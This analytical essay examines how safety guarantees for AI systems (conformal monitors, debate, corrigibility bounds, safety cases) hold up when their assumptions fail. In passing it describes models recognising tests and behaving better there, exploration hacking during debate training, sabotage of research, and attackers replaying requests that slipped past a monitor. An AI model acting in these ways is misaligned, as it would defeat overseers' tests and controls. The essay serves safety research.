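Current language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment, using questions designed to tell the two apart. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. If two distributions are a distance d apart, no classifier can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so the lowest and highest scores imply distances of at least about 0.31 and 0.53.

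With a distance of 0.53, the bound would allow a monitor that misses 2% of cases in testing to miss 55% in deployment. The monitor could do much better than that, since many of the differences may not affect it. For instance, the evaluation transcripts contained more short questions, and the deployment transcripts contained more coding sessions. But some differences do matter, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the test results misleading.

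Collecting more samples does not solve the problem. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that even testing whether two distributions over strings of n binary digits are the same can take a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2). For 100 digits, that is about 10¹⁵ samples, and most requests contain far more information than that many digits can hold.

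The task is much easier when both distributions come from language models, because a model's output includes the probability of each next token. Price and colleagues draw a text from one of the two models, chosen at random, and compute its probability p under one model and q under the other. The average of |p − q|/(p + q) over many such texts estimates the total variation distance. A developer can use this method to check whether a cheaper version of a model behaves like the original. It does not work for users' requests, since nobody can compute the probability that a user will write a given request.

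The measured distance can be large even between systems that most people would consider the same. Price and colleagues ran identical copies of a small Qwen model on two widely used software engines and asked for a story of 500 tokens. The distance was 0.586. When they changed only how many texts the engines processed together while computing the probabilities, the distance was 0.363 or 0.423. Small numerical differences accumulate over hundreds of tokens, so the two engines often write different stories, even if the stories are equally good. The distance includes every such difference, whether or not it affects safety.

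### Prediction intervals when the data drift

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to any model's predictions, and a stability bound on its guarantee shows how to ignore some irrelevant differences. Suppose a developer has 99 past cases and knows the size of the model's error in each. The method uses the 90th smallest error as the margin for the next prediction. If the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true value therefore falls within the margin at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

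The same reasoning can set a monitor's threshold. Suppose the monitor has scored 99 harmful requests. If it flags every request that scores at least as high as the second-lowest of them, it has a 2% chance of missing the next harmful request, assuming no ties.

Exchangeability fails when the data drift over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound on the damage. The method can give each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, so that older cases have less influence on the margin. For a target of 90%, the chance that the interval contains the true value is at least

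90% − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(R, Rⁱ),

where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. R is the list of errors for the past cases and the new one, and Rⁱ is that list when case i and the new case have swapped places. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap makes no difference to the distribution, so every distance is zero and the weights cost nothing in coverage.

For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the new case. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, and the total variation distance between a past case and the new one grows by 0.0001 with each step into the past. With equal weights, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. If each case has 1% less weight than the one after it, the loss is at most 2 points. However, this weighting makes the margin less precise, because the margin then depends mostly on the last few hundred cases.

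Barber and colleagues tested prediction intervals on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting how much power flowed between two states. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ordinary method's intervals did so 85.2% of the time, and the weighted method's, which were about 7% wider, did so 89.0% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the data into a random order, which makes the data exchangeable, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so the order of the data had caused most of its shortfall.

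The bound compares only lists of errors, not other features of the data. If electricity prices double but the model's errors keep the same distribution, the bound on the loss of coverage is zero. A developer still has to observe errors from the period in question to know the distances. Barber and colleagues point out that one can choose sensible weights with only a rough idea of how the data drift, but that neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage for a new case that is nothing like the old ones.

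They also note that the loss adds to the target error, which matters when the target is very strict. If a developer aims for an error rate of 0.1% and the bound allows a loss of 2 percentage points, the real rate could be 2.1%, or 21 times the target.

### Sensitivity analysis

When nobody can estimate the size of a violation, researchers can still report how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. Epidemiologists did this in the dispute over smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some genes might both incline people to smoke and cause lung cancer. *Sensitivity analysis* (Ye and Zhao, 2022) describes how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and a hidden factor explains all of the difference, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if only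 people with the factor got lung cancer, the ratio between the two groups' cancer rates could be no larger than the ratio between their rates of having the factor.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum turned this into a general method for studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one. The usual analysis assumes that both people in a pair were equally likely to be treated. Rosenbaum's method allows a hidden factor to make one person's odds of treatment up to Γ times the other's, where a Γ of 1 means no hidden bias. The researcher finds the smallest Γ at which the hidden factor alone could plausibly explain the result.

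In the 1960s, Cuyler Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers with similar non-smokers. In 122 of the pairs, exactly one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless and there were no hidden bias, the smoker would have died in about 61 of the 122 pairs. If smoking were harmless but hidden bias could make one person's odds of smoking five times the other's (Γ = 5), that number could rise to about 102. The probability of 110 or more would then be at most 2.3%, and it reaches the usual 5% threshold when Γ is just under 5.5. To explain the result, a gene would therefore have to raise the odds of smoking more than fivefold and almost perfectly predict lung cancer.

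Other conclusions are much more fragile. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, which compares two drugs for prostate cancer, reports 26 significant effects with an average tipping point of 1.14. A hidden factor that changed the odds of receiving one of the drugs by 14% could make a typical effect lose significance. The researchers advise caution, but they consider the likely bias small because other checks gave similar results.

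A sensitivity analysis replaces the objection that "there might be a hidden factor" with a number that readers can compare with what they know about real genes or prescribing habits. Ye and Zhao stress that it does not prove that there is no hidden bias. Rosenbaum also uses the method to choose between study designs before collecting data, and prefers the design whose conclusion could remain valid under more bias, other things being equal. A developer could use the same basis to choose between two ways of testing a monitor.

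Clinical researchers use similar analyses when patients drop out of a trial. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two trials in which researchers fill in the missing results and then make them steadily worse until the main conclusion changes. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, written for a trial of speech therapy, commits the researchers to calling the trial equivocal if plausible values for the missing results could overturn its conclusion.

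A report on the monitor could take the same form. It would state that the 10% limit holds up to a distance of 0.069, give the best available estimate of the distance, and explain which differences between testing and deployment could plausibly be that large. If a classifier has already shown that the distance is at least 0.10, the report would have to rely on direct tests instead.

### Different distances can give different answers

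The monitor's bound uses the distance between harmful requests in testing and harmful requests in deployment. The distance across all traffic could be badly misleading, though a developer might find it easier to measure. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the total variation distance across all traffic could be only 0.001 even when every harmful request in deployment is of a new kind that the monitor always misses.

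Total variation distance also does not reflect how extreme an outcome is. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, the policy that raised its average score to about 2,000 differed from the starting policy by a total variation distance of only about 0.001. A small distance limits the change in an average only if the quantity being averaged has a limited range, as a miss rate does. KL divergence, in other cases, can exaggerate a small difference. If one system produces some output 0.1% of the time and another never does, the KL divergence of the first from the second is infinite, even though the total variation distance may be as small as 0.001.

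A violation can be close to the maximum by one measure and almost harmless by another. Barber and colleagues describe a long series of yes-or-no outcomes in which the chance of "yes" alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If the chances are 50.5% and 49.5%, conformal prediction loses at most 2 percentage points of coverage. Yet the total variation distance between the whole series and any exchangeable one is close to 1, because the alternation becomes obvious in a long enough series. Whether an error in a reward function counts as serious can also depend on whether it is measured by the STARC distance or the ordinary distance. Before they see the estimates, developers should therefore choose a distance for which they can prove or demonstrate a limit on the harm they care about.

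### Violations that grow or that nobody listed

A measurement describes the system and its users at one time, but optimization can later make a violation larger. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of harmful requests, and attackers record which ones get through. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Once attackers send only requests that succeeded before, the monitor misses all of them. The distance between the old and new distributions of harmful requests is then 0.98, even if it was zero when the developer measured it.

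Training a policy against a reward model changes the policy's outputs, so measurements of the reward's tails on the starting model's outputs soon go out of date. Developers therefore need to repeat the measurement during training, using the current policy's outputs, and after deployment, using the requests people currently send.

The procedure also covers only assumptions that someone has thought to list. Earlier studies of whether models recognize tests used deployment transcripts from a mixture of models, which assumes that it doesn't matter which model wrote a transcript. Li and colleagues had six models each judge transcripts from all six. Every judge rated the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, though it would have accounted for none if the assumption were true. The effect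 was large enough to change which models appeared best at recognizing tests. The earlier studies could have reported narrow error bars despite this problem, because the error bars allowed for chance but not for the choice of writer.

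## What may a safety argument claim from an idealized guarantee?

Developers who rely on a theorem when deciding whether to use a system have to show that the theorem's assumptions hold well enough for that system. They can do this in a safety case, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this agent will not sabotage our research", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test result, a proof or some other evidence. It also lists defeaters, possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

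Suppose a theorem proves that a system is honest if five assumptions hold. A developer who relies on the theorem no longer needs direct evidence of honesty, but does need evidence for each assumption. For a developer who is 90% confident in each, the probability that all five hold is about 59% if the assumptions are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not.

### The guarantee behind AI debate

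AI debate is a proposal for supervising systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, the first agent traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one step. Eventually the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed.

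If each exchange in a debate halves the part of the argument in dispute, twenty exchanges reduce a million steps to one. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play by both sides, debate lets the same judge answer any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

The proof assumes that the judge decides the last step correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flawed step. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about people and the tasks.

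### Arguments too long to check

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors, so the honest debater does not know which range to dispute.

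Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem after encountering it in debates between people. They found that a dishonest debater could apparently construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

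Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

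### The prover-estimator protocol

The 2025 protocol no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then says whether these probabilities are too high or too low and picks a subclaim to split further. After several rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. The prover earns a reward only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

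Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, so it gets almost no reward.

An estimator could use the same tactic against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on each of ten true subclaims. The protocol therefore needs a new assumption, ρ-stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. When a claim requires all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. When the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

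The main result about training is a stability bound. Let d be the depth of the argument, and suppose that stability fails on at most a fraction δ of questions, and that the prover doesn't know all the relevant answers on at most the same fraction. If training gets close enough to the best strategies, the prover answers wrongly on fewer than

5 · ρ^(d+1) · δ

of the questions. With a ρ of 4 and a d of 5, the multiplier is 20,480, so a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows each assumption to fail on only 2.4 questions in a million. Confirming such a low failure rate by random checks would take about 1.2 million of them without a single failure.

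Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an argument is unstable, a good estimator defeats it, whether or not its conclusion is true. But safety then depends on the estimator. The theorem establishes that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof constructs that estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

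The July 2026 version of the paper reports that an incorrect definition of stability caused an error in an earlier version's main theorem. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error. A safety case that cited the earlier version would have relied on a faulty proof.

### A safety case with gaps

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shortly before the prover-estimator paper came out. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

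| Claim | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Training has found nearly the best debating strategies | Returns from training are diminishing, but no reliable method rules out exploration hacking |
| Those strategies give correct answers in most cases | A proof about the protocol, trial debates to test judges, and nothing yet for stability |
| The error rate stays low during use | Training by debate continues during use |
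| A low error rate cannot cause serious harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

In exploration hacking, a system deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. The proof in the second row cannot rule this out, because it describes what happens once the debaters play well.

The theorem also does not establish that the answers are true. It compares them with what people would conclude if they judged every branch of the argument, which would take too much work in practice. A developer needs separate evidence that judging every branch would lead to the truth. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones.

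In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily judges are misled. Each of 369 people read a debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

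This is good evidence that judges make systematic errors, but it does not measure how often trained debaters would exploit them. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick, even though debate is supposed to expose such flaws.

The fourth claim needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. A run then has 10 bad actions on average, and if the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million reaches 30. But if one run in twenty contains 200 bad actions and the others none, the average is still 1%, and the agent can sabotage 5% of the runs. The sketch assumes that continued training keeps the error rate low within each run. The debate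 theorem does not support that assumption, since it limits only the average error rate over questions.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also restrict it to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster.

### When proofs of difficulty carry over

Impossibility theorems also assume ideal agents, but for them the idealization can make the conclusion stronger. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some artificial. They exchange messages until every pair agrees, to within ε and with high probability, on the expected value of each of M objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they need is at least proportional to

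M · N² · log(1/ε),

however rational they are and however much computing power they have.

Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. This follows because an ideal agent can imitate a limited one. If real agents could reach agreement with fewer bits than the theorem requires, ideal agents could copy them, which would contradict the theorem. A proof that alignment is feasible for ideal agents doesn't extend to real ones in this way, since real agents can't imitate ideal ones. This is why the original debate theorem did not carry over to real agents.

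The argument requires real agents to face a problem at least as hard as the one in the proof, which is doubtful here. The theorem shows that some set of objectives and initial beliefs requires this much communication, but not that human values do. Someone who objects to theft in one shop will probably object to it in the next, so one message can settle many objectives. The model also requires all the AIs to agree with each other, which developers may not need.

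The bound is also modest unless the number of objectives is enormous. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.01, the expression in the bound equals about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, but developers already train language models on far more text than that. Communication becomes impractical if each of 2¹⁰⁰ situations needs its own unrelated objective. Nayebi accepts that alignment is feasible in principle if people limit the objectives and exploit the structure of the task. The theorem therefore supports the claim that no method can align AI with every conceivable set of values, but not that aligning it with actual human values is intractable.

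Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible, but the guarantee is much weaker for real agents than for ideal ones. For two ideal agents with the same initial beliefs, one objective and very loose standards of agreement, the bound is on the order of 2,000 messages. For agents with limited computing power that only loosely imitate ideal ones, the corresponding bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits, and closer imitation would make it larger still. This is an upper limit for one way of reaching agreement, so real agents may need fewer steps, but the bound gives no useful assurance that they can agree.

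### A bound on failures of corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure. In a one-round game with an off-switch, an agent that maximizes exactly these goals always waits for approval and tells the truth.

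Real agents would learn the goals imperfectly and plan imperfectly. As in robust control, the theorem includes the size of these errors:

chance of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (planning error + 4 · goal error).

Each Δ is a safety margin that depends on the weights. If all three margins are 1, the planning error is 0.01, and the goal error is 0.005, then the chance of failure is at most 9%.

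The goal error in this formula is the largest error across all possible situations. The paper's abstract describes the goals as learned to a given mean-squared error, but a small average error does not limit the largest error. Testing cannot establish the largest error unless something else limits how the error varies between situations.

A second theorem covers T rounds, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ. The bound is still proportional to the errors, but it also contains the factor

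1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem's conditions make this worse. Δ₃ has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight scaled by its largest possible value. But Δ₃ is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one round away must therefore count for less than a ninth of an immediate one. Over ten rounds, the factor is then more than 400 million. A failure rate below 1% would require errors of less than about one part in 40 billion, even before the margins are taken into account.

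The theorem also guarantees that the agent will benefit people over many rounds if the errors are small enough. As stated, that condition allows no error, because it requires the worst expected usefulness in any round to reach the highest usefulness possible. A safety case could use the one-round bound with evidence about the largest error, but the bound for many rounds gives almost no assurance about an agent that works for hours.

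Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. This is again a worst-case result, and a developer has to check only one agent and can design it to be easy to check. Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

### Safeguards that fail together

If no single guarantee is strong enough, developers can combine several safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. They calculate that the chance of all ten failing is one in 10 billion if the safeguards fail independently, but still 10% if they always fail together.

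Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose ten safeguards each have a 10% overall chance of failing, and all rely on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false. If the assumption is false, they all fail. Otherwise, they fail independently.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Ten, independent | 0.00000001% |
| Ten, with a shared assumption | 1% |
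| Twenty, with the same shared assumption | 1% |
| Ten with the shared assumption, plus one independent safeguard that fails half the time | 0.5% |

The shared assumption makes total failure 100 million times as likely. Adding ten more safeguards that need the assumption hardly reduces that risk, but adding one unreliable safeguard that doesn't need it halves the risk.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. RLHF, its variant that uses AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share five of these conditions, including deception that emerges early in training and tasks whose results are as hard to evaluate as to produce. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system generalizes dangerously from its alignment training.

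The comparison rests on theoretical arguments, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some of its entries also rely on idealized guarantees. For example, Dung and Mai rate debate as resistant to deception because honest strategies provably succeed, but Buhl and colleagues treat deception during debate training as an unsolved problem. If that rating is wrong, debate shares another weakness with RLHF. Dung and Mai recommend combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and edits concepts in a model's activations, but they also list early deception as a weakness of that method.

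### Design guides, premises and false security

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use their theorems largely to guide the design of experiments. The proofs suggest letting one debater express uncertainty instead of having to find the exact flaw, and rewarding the other for exposing inconsistent estimates. Researchers can test these ideas without first establishing that real arguments are stable. So far, experiments with simpler forms of debate have improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Buhl and colleagues report that this improvement has not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no extra information.

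Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety argument with a theorem as one premise. The sketch cannot yet justify using a system, but it shows which evidence is missing, and it became the basis of the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. If researchers find ways to measure stability and detect exploration hacking, they can fill those gaps and work out how large a violation of the theorem's conditions would overturn the conclusion.

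Critics worry that a formal argument will make people feel safer than they should. Dung and Mai note that a mathematical definition of safety may be too narrow and allow some catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that developers of AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A theorem can encourage this mistake by directing attention to the hazards it covers. The criticism would apply fully to a company that cited only the debate theorem, but it applies less to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who list its defeaters and acknowledge its gaps.

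### The demand for worst-case guarantees

Averages and test results are not enough if a system might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm. A 2026 post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour from the network's structure, even if no test has triggered it. Developers would then train the network until the estimate was low enough. The central rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what has been observed.

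The post illustrates the rule by asking whether more of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Ordinary sampling would extend this 4% surplus to all the numbers. The method in the post counts only the observed surplus of 40 and assumes that the unchecked numbers split evenly.

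That assumption could also be false. ARC's researchers expect that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, some structure explains the error, and that they can correct the estimate once they find that structure. They acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. Their results for neural networks so far hold on average over random weights, but training makes weights far from random.

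Cryptography may also present an obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except how it behaves. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, studying the finished network would not be enough. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.
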